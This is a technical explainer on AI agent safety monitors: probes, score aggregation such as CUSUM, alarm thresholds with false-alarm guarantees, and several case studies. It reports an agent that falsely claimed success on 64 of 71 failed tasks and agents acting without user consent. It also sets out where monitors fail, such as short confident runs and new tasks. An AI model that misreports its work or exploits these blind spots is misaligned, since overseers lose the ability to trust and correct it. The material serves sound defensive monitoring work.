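With an exponential moving average, the monitor only has to store one number. The average suits short bursts of high scores because recent scores count most. With α = 0.5, which Kramár and colleagues used, each score loses half its weight at every update. After a long burst, the separation is 1.73 times that of a single score, provided the scores vary independently.

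An exponential moving average (EMA) over tokens with α = 0.5 gives almost no weight to anything more than ten tokens back, so it can't connect a file the agent read in step 3 with an email it sends in step 9. To connect them, the builder needs a second average over steps or a rule that uses scores from further back. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages over a sliding window during training and uses an EMA while the model generates text.

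### Cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far the scores exceed an allowance k:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. With k = 0.5 and step scores of 0.2, 1.1, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.6, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Score S | W before + S − k | New W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
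| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.2 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.3 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 1.2, the alarm goes off at step 5. The same score of 1.6 at step 1 would have given W = 1.1 and no alarm, so the alarm at step 5 depends on the evidence from steps 2 and 3.

CUSUM suits harm that begins partway through a run and continues. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening can't offset the scores of later harmful steps. The best allowance, k, follows from the log-likelihood ratio. If safe scores have a mean of 0, unsafe scores have a mean of d and both have a variance of 1, the ratio for one step is d(S − d/2). Setting k = d/2 makes each step add an amount proportional to this ratio, so k = 0.5 suits unsafe steps that average 1.

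The scores should be the weighted sums z, because the logistic function limits how much one very suspicious step can add. Correlated steps are a bigger problem. If a harmless task about computer security raises every score to an average of 0.7, W grows by about 0.2 per step and reaches 5 after 25 steps. The monitor in *CURA* also uses a CUSUM.

*TRACE* (2026) trains a cumulative risk score that can never fall during a model's response. This suits harm that can't be undone, but a false rise stays in the score until the end.

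For the five scores in the example, the rules give:

| Rule | Result | Pattern it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.70 | Slightly raised scores throughout |
| Maximum | 1.60 | One clearly unsafe step |
| Attention-weighted, using exp(S) as the weight | 1.09 | A few places that the features can identify |
| EMA with α = 0.5, highest value | 0.91 | A short burst |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5, highest value | 1.30 | A change that persists |

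The results are on different scales, so each rule needs its own threshold.

### Probes for million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems when they built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google DeepMind. Their cyberattack probes had to handle prompts of up to about a million tokens. Training on prompts that long would have cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations don't fit into the accelerators' memory. They therefore wanted a probe that they could train on short prompts and that would still work on long ones.

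Older probes either missed attacks in long prompts or raised too many false alarms. A linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, since a short request has almost no effect on the average of a million tokens. A linear probe that took the highest value of an exponential moving average (EMA) missed only 1.7%, but it raised false alarms on 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The attention probe missed 88%. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but in their results it raised none on harmless long prompts.

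Their selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. For each token j, it then computes an attention weight αⱼ and a value vⱼ. It averages the values within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

score = the largest value over t of (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ)/(αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

The weights in the denominator come only from the window, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack's score. A related design, MultiMax, uses no windows. It has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and adds up the highest token score from each head.

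The probes were trained on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. The test had nine parts. Four contained harmless prompts: ordinary short requests, short security questions, multi-turn security conversations, and coding requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other five contained short attacks, attacks hidden in long code, attacks that developed over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

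To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates on separate validation data:

(w₁e₁ + … + wₘeₘ)/(w₁ + … + wₘ)

The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, the miss rate on attacks 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. Attacks are rare, so a small false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would affect far more users than a similar miss rate. Blocking an occasional harmless security question seemed acceptable. The validation data for the threshold contained no long prompts.

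| Classifier | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Reported weighted test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest EMA | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
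| Highest window average (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.14% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The selected probe came close to the performance of the attention probe trained on long prompts. Taking maxima over a million tokens can cause many false alarms. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% on ordinary short requests to 82.1% on long ones. The false alarm rate per run rises with the number of steps in a similar way.

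The individual error rates are more informative than the totals. Applying the stated weights to the selected probe's nine rates gives 4.2%, not the reported 2.64%. Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) had lower reported errors than every probe, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The linear baseline may also be weaker than necessary. On other datasets, its median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression, probably because the training settings suited larger probes. But poor training is unlikely to explain the baseline's 99% miss rate on long attacks, because it missed only 14% of short ones.

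A cascade of a probe and Flash gave the best results. Flash judged only the prompts whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. When Flash judged 8% of the prompts, the pair had a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a pair can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

The selected probe still missed 42% of rewritten attacks, and Flash missed 21%. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it did not test whether a probe can flag a response or an agent's run while it is still in progress.

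### Stopping a response partway

Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, tested a probe that reads layer 21 of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and scores the tokens as the model produces them. A separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each finished response safe or unsafe, so the main results measure the probe's agreement with Qwen3Guard. They are reported as F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both precision and recall are high.

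On finished responses, a small neural network scored 0.941 and a single direction scored 0.892. Taking the maximum score over all tokens worked best, but the mean of the top three token scores and the maximum over the last 20 tokens were within 0.005 of it. The 90th percentile did badly on long responses.

For responses in progress, Shu and colleagues separated the choice of how to smooth the scores from the choice of when to stop the model. The monitor could stop the model at the first score above the threshold, after several such scores in total, or after several in a row. It could also use a counter that leaks over time, or add up how far the scores exceeded the threshold, which resembles CUSUM.

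They recorded the token scores once and replayed them through about 20,000 combinations of settings. When checking every second token, the best combination for each dataset scored 0.899 on their own Chinese data, 0.750 on the English dataset BeaverTails and 0.792 on a set of Chinese attacks. They chose the settings on the same responses they used to calculate these scores, so the figures are optimistic. On their own data, the monitor stopped about 92% of unsafe responses within the first fifth of each response's tokens.

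The probe did less well when compared with human labels on 1,000 BeaverTails responses. At its default threshold, it had 93% precision but only 35% recall. Tuning the threshold for this dataset gave 80% precision, 79% recall and an F1 of 0.795, while two full safety models had F1 scores of about 0.85.

Checking every second token changed F1 by less than one point compared with checking every token. Checking every hundredth token reduced recall to between 19% and 27%, because many unsafe passages were 10 to 100 tokens long and fell between checks. An agent monitor that scores only the end of each step could miss short unsafe passages in the same way.

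For deployment, they recommend taking the highest of the last ten scores at each step and stopping once 20 of these values have exceeded the threshold. A single spike can't trigger this rule. On finished responses, however, the plain maximum worked best. The rule's count never goes down, so if 1% of the values in a safe text exceed the threshold, it reaches 20 after 2,000 values on average. The tests stopped at 1,024 tokens, so anyone using the rule for a long agent run should reset the count or let it decay over time.

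### Learning risk for unfinished runs

The builder fixes all of these rules in advance. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to learn how risk develops over an agent's run. A separate open model with 4 or 8 billion parameters reads the transcript, and TRACES takes its activations at every action. It compares them with eight learned patterns, adds the change since the previous action, and passes everything to a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the run at each step. The output is the estimated chance that the run will turn out unsafe.

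The labels describe only whole runs, so the training has to decide what the score should be earlier. In safe runs, every step gets a target of 0. In unsafe runs, every step gets a target of 1, but the early steps count less. At step t of T, the weight is

wₜ = ((t/T − ρ)/(1 − ρ))^γ, or 0 if t/T is below ρ

With ρ = 0.2 and γ = 1, for example, the first two steps of a ten-step run have no weight, step 6 has a weight of 0.5 and step 10 a weight of 1. Training also penalises the network if a later step in an unsafe run doesn't score sufficiently higher than an earlier one.

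The main benchmark, ATBench, has 1,000 recorded runs, 497 of them unsafe, with about nine turns each. Li and colleagues used 60% of the runs for training and 20% for testing. They measured early detection by averaging the AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. They compared TRACES with AgentDoG, a language model they had trained to classify complete runs.

| Monitor | Accuracy on complete runs | Average early AUROC | Unsafe runs flagged before the last step |
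| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDoG, 8B model | 82.5% | 0.629 | 54.5% |
| TRACES, 8B model | 85.5% | 0.779 | 41.4% |
| TRACES, 4B model | 83.0% | 0.822 | 47.5% |

TRACES separates safe from unsafe runs much better at an early stage, but at the chosen thresholds it flags fewer than half of the unsafe runs before their last step. The benefit of the recurrent network is unclear. A version that scored steps separately and combined the highest scores had an early AUROC of 0.761 on ATBench, close to the full 8B version's 0.779. On another benchmark, ASSE-Safety, the gap was larger (0.649 against 0.803).

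In one run, the agent created a checkout for a $129.99 product without asking the user. The TRACES score had already jumped four steps earlier, when the agent copied personal details into a customer database. In another run, the user told the agent to ignore credit limits, and the agent ran up costs through many ordinary-looking tool calls, but the score stayed low throughout. TRACES also raised a false alarm on an agent that checked an invoice and its payee before sending a payment reminder.

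Performance dropped on new data. Training the 4B version on ATBench instead of ASSE-Security lowered its early AUROC on ASSE-Security from 0.969 to 0.697, but raised the share of unsafe runs it flagged early from 56.3% to 78.8%. A higher early detection rate can therefore mean only that the monitor raises more alarms on safe and unsafe runs alike.

### Why the first few steps are misleading

A score trained on finished runs can work poorly near the start of a run. AgentDoG, for example, classified 82.5% of complete runs correctly, but its AUROC early in a run was much closer to chance.

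Part of the problem is random variation. Suppose a monitor averages independent step scores that, in safe runs, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the builder sets the threshold so that 1% of safe runs exceed it after 50 steps. That threshold is 0.33. After one step, 37% of safe runs exceed it, because a single score varies more than an average of 50.

The opening may also contain no evidence of what comes later. Suppose 100 runs begin the same way and 20 later become unsafe. After the first step, the best possible score for each run is 0.2. A well-fitted model trained with the final label copied to every step would give that score. But with few training runs, a flexible model can memorise details of the openings and give some of them scores near 1.

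When Li and colleagues copied the label, the monitor flagged 86.9% of unsafe runs early on ATBench, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were correct, compared with 75.9% for the standard version. Copying the label doesn't always cause too many alarms, though. On ASSE-Safety, it barely changed the precision of early alarms (78.0% against 77.5%) and reduced early detection from 39.2% to 27.1%.

Giving early unsafe steps less weight in training also lowers the scores for early steps. If the 20 unsafe openings count half as much as the 80 safe ones, the best-fitting score is 10/90, or 0.11, instead of 0.2. If they have no weight, it is 0. A low score at step 1 may therefore reflect this weighting rather than a low risk.

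An early score can also reflect the type of task instead of the agent's behaviour, as probably happened with the task types in *SafetyDrift*. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report negative results for three methods of predicting harmful actions from a model's internals. They warn that measurements of this kind may describe the prompt or the current situation without predicting what the model will do.

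*Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses another training target for partial text. Its monitor, StreamGuard, learns to predict how harmful the likely continuations are instead of waiting for an explicit violation. The paper reports that StreamGuard has higher recall and intervenes in time more often than a comparable monitor that looks for the point where a response becomes unsafe. For agents, getting continuations would require simulated tools and websites, or many recorded runs with similar openings.

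The builder should test the score at fixed step numbers, such as steps 1, 3, 10 and 30. A test after 20% of each run relies on the run's final length, which isn't available to a live monitor. If the scores of safe runs vary with the step number, the monitor needs either a threshold that varies with it or a minimum number of steps before it can raise an alarm. A minimum is a poor choice if the agent can take risky actions early, such as sending an email in step 2, because it leaves the first few steps unprotected.

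## Setting the alarm threshold

Once the monitor produces one score per run, its builders must decide how high a score raises an alarm. They set this threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept, by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed unsafe runs, or by using recorded safe runs in a way that guarantees a limit on false alarms.

The examples below use the separation of 2.24 that LDA achieved in the two-feature example. Scores for safe runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and scores for unsafe runs follow one with a mean of 2.24. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The agent completes 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them unsafe.

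### A budget for false alarms

For LDA, allowing alarms on 1% of safe runs gives a calculated threshold of 2.33 and a recall of 46%. Each day the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and catches 4.6 of the 10 unsafe runs. Its precision is 4.6/104.5, or 4.4%, so reviewers read about 22 false alarms for every unsafe run they find.

In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. Recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when unsafe runs become rarer, but precision collapses:

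| Base rate | Unsafe runs a day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 464 | 90 | 84% |
| 1% | 100 | 46 | 99 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.6 | 100 | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |

A higher threshold improves precision but greatly reduces recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be about 3.9 for half of the alarms to be correct. The monitor then raises one false alarm every two days, but recall is only 5%.

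Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore be misleading. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that detects software agents stuck in loops. At a high threshold, all of its alarms were correct and it caught 11.3% of failures. The paper describes this setting as suitable for resetting the agent automatically. At a lower threshold, described as suitable for alerting a person, it caught 85.2% of failures with 86.4% precision. But the paper also reports an F1 of 0.904 and a lift of 1.02 on this agent. If lift has its usual meaning, precision divided by the base rate, at least 80% of the runs were failures. A precision of 86.4% would then be only slightly higher than the precision of flagging runs at random, and the lower threshold would raise alarms on more than half of the successful runs.

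### Weighing the two errors

A budget doesn't take into account how bad a missed run is. If p is the probability that a run is unsafe, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This assumes that an alarm always prevents the harm and that a correct alarm costs nothing to review.

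If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when p, the probability that a run is unsafe, exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. That is twice the base rate, so a score at the threshold is about twice as common among unsafe runs as among safe ones. That score is 1.43. At this threshold, the false alarm rate is 7.7% and recall is 79%, which means about 766 false alarms and 7.9 catches a day.

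If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the total loss at this threshold is about 1,810 units a day. Under the 1% budget it is about 2,780, because the monitor misses 3.3 more unsafe runs, which outweighs the 666 false alarms it avoids. With no monitor, the loss is 5,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | False alarm rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Caught a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
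| 100 | 1.6% | 54% | 159 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 7.7% | 79% | 766 | 7.9 |
| 2,500 | 24% | 94% | 2,390 | 9.4 |

The result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and few operators know this. For example, it is hard to compare a resignation letter sent by mistake with a minute of a reviewer's time. Operators can still use the calculation to check whether a budget makes sense. In this example, a budget of 1% is the best choice only if a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks a miss is far worse than that should accept more false alarms.

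The rule also needs a real probability, and the monitor's risk score often isn't one. If the builder fitted the score to equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, a run at the threshold, with a 0.2% probability of being unsafe, gets a risk score of 0.67. Comparing the raw score with 1/501 would then raise an alarm on almost every run. The builder can correct the offset for the true base rate, or set the threshold directly by trying values on labelled runs and adding up the errors, weighted by how bad each kind is. Kramár and colleagues did the latter with their weighted error rate.

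Setting the threshold from costs alone doesn't limit the reviewers' workload. If 100 runs a day became unsafe instead of 10, the same cost ratio would lead to about 3,430 false alarms a day. An operator with enough staff for only 200 reviews a day also needs to cap the number of daily alarms.

### Why past false alarm rates are too optimistic

Both calculations assume that the builder knows exactly how the scores of safe cases are distributed. In practice, the builder has a calibration set, and the obvious method is to pick the threshold that 5% of the set's safe cases score above.

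In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases safe. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the safe cases exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5%, and choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better. The rate measured on a sample can be higher or lower than the true rate, so when the measured rate is set right at the limit, the true rate exceeds the limit about half the time.

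The calibration set should also contain one score per run, not one per step. A monitor that checks every step raises an alarm in a run exactly when the run's highest score exceeds the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) therefore reduces each successful run to its highest score and sets the threshold on those scores. With this method, 100 safe runs of 50 steps each provide 100 calibration scores, not 5,000. The resulting limit on false alarms applies to whole runs, regardless of their length or how strongly their steps are correlated.

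### A conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a group of methods that derive guarantees from how a new case ranks among old ones. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use it to detect unusual cases with a calibration set that contains only normal ones. For risk scores, the p-value of a new run is

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

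where n is the number of calibration runs. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is at most the target rate.

With 100 safe runs and a target of 10%, the alarm goes off when a new run's score exceeds the 91st smallest calibration score. If the new run is also safe, it is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places when ranked with the 100 old ones, and it sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top 10. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 10/101, or 9.9%, and ties can only lower it. Using the 90th smallest score would raise the probability to 11/101, slightly over the target.

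The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 101 runs is equally probable. This holds if the runs come independently from the same mix of tasks, users and agent versions, but not if the builder calibrates on calendar tasks and the agent then starts editing code. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or even useful, so a monitor that produced random numbers would have the same false alarm rate, although it would catch almost nothing.

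The 9.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with one calibration set may care more about the rate it will get with that set. In their formula, this rate follows a Beta distribution. With 100 calibration runs, there is a 45% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 10% and a 5.5% chance that it is above 15%. Alarm decisions on all later runs depend on the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so bad luck in drawing it doesn't average out over the following months.

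### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter requirement. The builder chooses a limit α on the false alarm rate and an error probability δ, and the true false alarm rate must be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the builder has at most a 5% chance of getting a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 10%.

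A threshold is certified only if the data reject the hypothesis that its false alarm rate is above 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the chance of four or fewer alarms in 100 safe runs would be 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%. So at most four of the 100 runs may raise an alarm, and the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th.

| | Conformal | Learn-then-Test |
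| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration runs allowed above the threshold, of 100 | 9 | 4 |
| Average true false alarm rate | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 10% | 45% | 2.4% |
| Recall at the average rate, for a separation of 2.24 | 83% | 72% |

The stricter guarantee costs about 11 percentage points of recall here, because the threshold has to leave room for an unlucky calibration set.

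Builders usually test many thresholds, and each test is another chance to certify a bad one by luck. A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 50 candidate thresholds, δ falls from 5% to 0.1% for each, so a threshold could raise at most one alarm in 100 runs and still pass.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The builder must fix the order of the thresholds before looking at the calibration scores, usually from highest to lowest. The builder then tests each threshold at the full 5% level, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. This selects a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Later bad thresholds add no risk, because the builder reaches them only if the first bad one has already passed.

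### How many safe runs a guarantee needs

If none of n safe runs raises an alarm, the builder can certify a limit α when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The left side of the first inequality is the chance of seeing no alarms if the true rate were α. At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% needs 29 safe runs, 5% needs 59, 1% needs 299 and 0.1% needs 2,995. With fewer runs, a threshold at the highest safe score can't be certified, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that no lower threshold can be either. In that case, the procedure of Sadhuka and colleagues sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

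Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, ran into this problem with a monitor for browser agents. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but the calibration data covered only 23 independent safe task templates, and a 10% limit requires at least 29. Gao reports that no threshold could be set, rather than presenting the absence of false alarms as a success.

The minimum number of runs also gives a poor threshold, because it allows no false alarms in the calibration set. More runs let the builder get closer to the budget. For a limit of 1% and a separation of 2.24:

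| Safe runs | False alarms allowed among them | Average true rate | Recall at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 44% |
| Distribution known exactly | – | 1% | 46% |

Safe runs are usually easy to collect, so a builder has little reason to stop at 299.

Sadhuka and colleagues divide the probability of the scores so far in an unsuccessful run by their probability in a successful one. In theory, setting a threshold for this ratio requires no calibration runs. The ratio starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 in successful runs. By a result Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that it ever reaches 100 in a successful run is therefore at most 1%, however many steps the run has. More generally, a threshold of 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. This requires the exact probabilities, but Sadhuka and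 colleagues estimate the ratio with logistic regression. They therefore set the threshold from calibration runs, which keeps the guarantee valid even when the estimate is poor.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

Learn-then-Test assumes independent runs from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. For example, if a slow server raised the scores of all the calibration runs and the new run by the same amount, their order could still be random, but 100 such runs would contain less information than 100 independent ones. Gao points out that exchangeability alone doesn't support the stricter guarantee.

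Gao also tested the monitors on new tasks. The monitors predicted whether an agent would carry out an injection it had just read. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at one task, and any alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Gao had 100 safe calibration cases and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, as the 10% limit requires. On 75 safe cases with new user tasks, the main monitors raised false alarms in 18.7–20.0%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%. The guarantee of the 10% limit did not cover the new tasks, even though the threshold was calculated correctly.

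The same problem arises in monitoring robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a conformal threshold that varies with the step number, which also accounts for scores that naturally rise or fall during a run. According to the paper, its guarantee holds only approximately when the robot gets tasks that were not in the calibration set.

One group of users can get most of the false alarms even when the overall rate is within the limit. In Gao's test with a 5% limit, a monitor that read only the visible history raised false alarms in 2.7% of all safe cases but in 14.3% of those set in the messaging application Slack. Separate thresholds for each application would fix this, but each threshold would need its own set of safe runs.

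Mislabelled calibration runs usually push the threshold too high. If five of the 100 supposedly safe runs are unsafe and have the highest scores, setting the threshold at the 91st smallest score gives an actual false alarm rate of about 5% instead of 10%, and the monitor catches fewer unsafe runs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) often finds this pattern in experiments. It also warns that the false alarm rate can exceed the target if the hidden unsafe runs score lower than the safe ones. This could happen with a deception probe that ranks lies below honest answers.

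A score with only a few possible values can leave the builder without a usable threshold. If 20% of safe runs get the highest score, any threshold that lets the monitor raise alarms will exceed a 10% false alarm budget. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem for monitors that sort runs into a small number of risk states. Of 48 trained versions with a 10% budget, 25 never raised an alarm on the test runs. The method worked on one benchmark, τ²-Bench, where one setting reached 83.7% recall with a false alarm rate of 8.8%.

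Builders can also update the threshold as new runs finish. In robot simulations, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) kept the false alarm rate at 8.2–8.9% across test suites this way, compared with 8.2–23.2% for an older method with a fixed threshold. But the updated monitor's rate rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed together. In one suite, the monitor flagged 94% of failures when it updated only on successful runs, but 29% when it updated on all runs, because the failures' high scores pushed the threshold up. An agent monitor that updates itself on unreviewed traffic could miss more failures for the same reason.

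### CURA: an alarm with a certified false alarm rate

*CURA* applies Learn-then-Test to a computer-use agent. The agent runs on the model qwen3.7-plus and has three stages, which check whether a task is feasible, plan it, and carry it out with mouse, keyboard and code. It fully solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed the other 71.

In 64 of the 71 failures, the agent claimed success at the end, and it never declared failure, so an operator couldn't rely on its own report. The agent may have misreported partly because its last stage was instructed not to question the earlier decision that the task was feasible.

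At every step, the monitor computes six signals from the agent's visible reasoning, its actions and its screenshots:

- how often the agent's reasoning in the last ten steps contained phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step's duration, token count, reasoning length and screen change were for that type of action, compared with successful runs
- how much the next screen differed from a prediction based on successful runs
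- how many tokens the agent wrote
- how its visits were spread over different screens
- how new the current screen was, with less novelty counting as more risk

The monitor rescales each signal by its mean and standard deviation, then adds or subtracts it. The researchers fixed the weights of this projection in advance at plus or minus one, so they didn't need labelled failures to fit them. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 accumulates the results, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold by testing values from high to low on successful runs, using exact binomial tests at 95% confidence, and keeping the last value that passed.

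The table shows the results on the calibration runs and the averages from 200 random splits. In each split, the researchers tested the false alarm rate on separate successful runs. Lead time is the median number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run, for the failures the monitor caught.

| False alarm budget | Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall | Lead time | False alarm rate, separate runs | Recall, repeated splits |
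| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 14.0% | 56% |

The false alarm rate on separate runs exceeded the budget in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the method allows. The lead times are weaker evidence of early warning than they appear. The strictest budget has the longest lead, probably because it catches only very long failures, which still have many steps left when the alarm goes off. An alarm 31 steps before the end of a run may also be too late if the agent deleted the wrong file at step 5.

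The researchers also tested a version based on Ville's result, which allows checking after every step without setting the run length in advance. With the false alarm limit set at 10%, its actual rate was 9.7%. It raised alarms earlier but caught fewer failures.

### Is it better than counting tokens?

Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so a monitor could do well just by measuring length. On complete runs, a combination of eight signals had an AUROC of 0.828, while the output token count alone had 0.802. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.101).

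For alarms during a run, the researchers calibrated two simpler monitors in the same way. One applied a CUSUM to the token count alone, and the other raised an alarm when a run reached a fixed number of steps, which was 40 for the 10% budget. The table gives the number of failures caught, out of 71:

| False alarm budget | Six signals | Tokens only | Number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 13 |
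| 10% | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 20% | 43 | 27 | 33 |

All these counts come from the calibration runs. The six signals have a clear advantage at the 20% budget. At 10% they catch six more failures, which chance might explain, and at 5% they catch one more. An operator with a tight budget could start with the token count and add the screenshot model only if it helps on their own runs.

### What the monitor misses

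At the 10% budget, *CURA* caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught only two of nine in the browser, and none of the five in the document editor and the media player. The missed runs typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of success.

In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style. The run would have scored 0.29, whereas the same agent scored 0.99 when the plan had the right content. Nothing in the agent's behaviour distinguished the two runs, so no threshold on these signals could have caught the bad one.

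The threshold also failed to carry over to another planner. When the researchers switched the planning model to Claude Opus 5 without changing the monitor, the monitor's AUROC was 0.717 and its false alarm rate tripled. Tripling the 6.6% measured at the 10% budget would give about 20%, twice the certified limit. The certificate applies only to the kind of successful run used for calibration, so the builder has to recalibrate after changing the model. The builder may also need different signals. On a weaker agent with 7 billion parameters, which tended to repeat itself until it ran out of steps, adding the visual signal made the combined score worse than run length alone.

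The certificate covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Neither the 42% recall nor the precision has a comparable guarantee. On this benchmark, where a fifth of the runs failed, 30 of the 49 alarms (61%) at the 10% budget were correct. If one run in 1,000 failed, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 0.6%.

*CURA* also predicts task failure, not safety violations. The benchmark checks whether the agent reached the required result, and the monitor treats every run that did as normal. If an agent filed a document correctly but gave itself access to the whole account, the run would count as a success and could help set the threshold. Sending the resignation letter would count as a failure, but the monitor might miss it because the agent reads one email and promptly sends one letter, taking few steps and repeating nothing, much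 like the failures the monitor missed. To use this procedure for safety, a builder would have to calibrate on runs checked for unsafe actions and choose signals that respond to what the agent does and for whom.

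## Testing the score before and after deployment

A monitor can stay within its false alarm limit and still detect nothing, so the builder also has to test whether the score measures risk. The six tests below each check for a different fault. Their order matters because a fault covered by an early test, such as test data that repeat the training data, makes every later result unreliable.

### Split by task and attack template

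Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and 5 attack templates (fixed wordings into which an attacker inserts a goal), with 10 attempts at each combination. If the builder randomly assigns 80% of these 2,000 runs to training, practically every test run will share both its task and its attack wording with some training runs. A direction can therefore still rely on shared wording even if the builder keeps each run in a single fold.

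To prevent this, the builder holds out whole tasks and whole templates. The builder fits the score on the 1,280 runs from 32 tasks and 4 templates, then tests it on the 80 runs that pair the other 8 tasks with the fifth template. The remaining 640 runs share a task or a template with the training data, so the builder leaves them out of this round. Rotating the held-out tasks and templates eventually puts every run in a test set.

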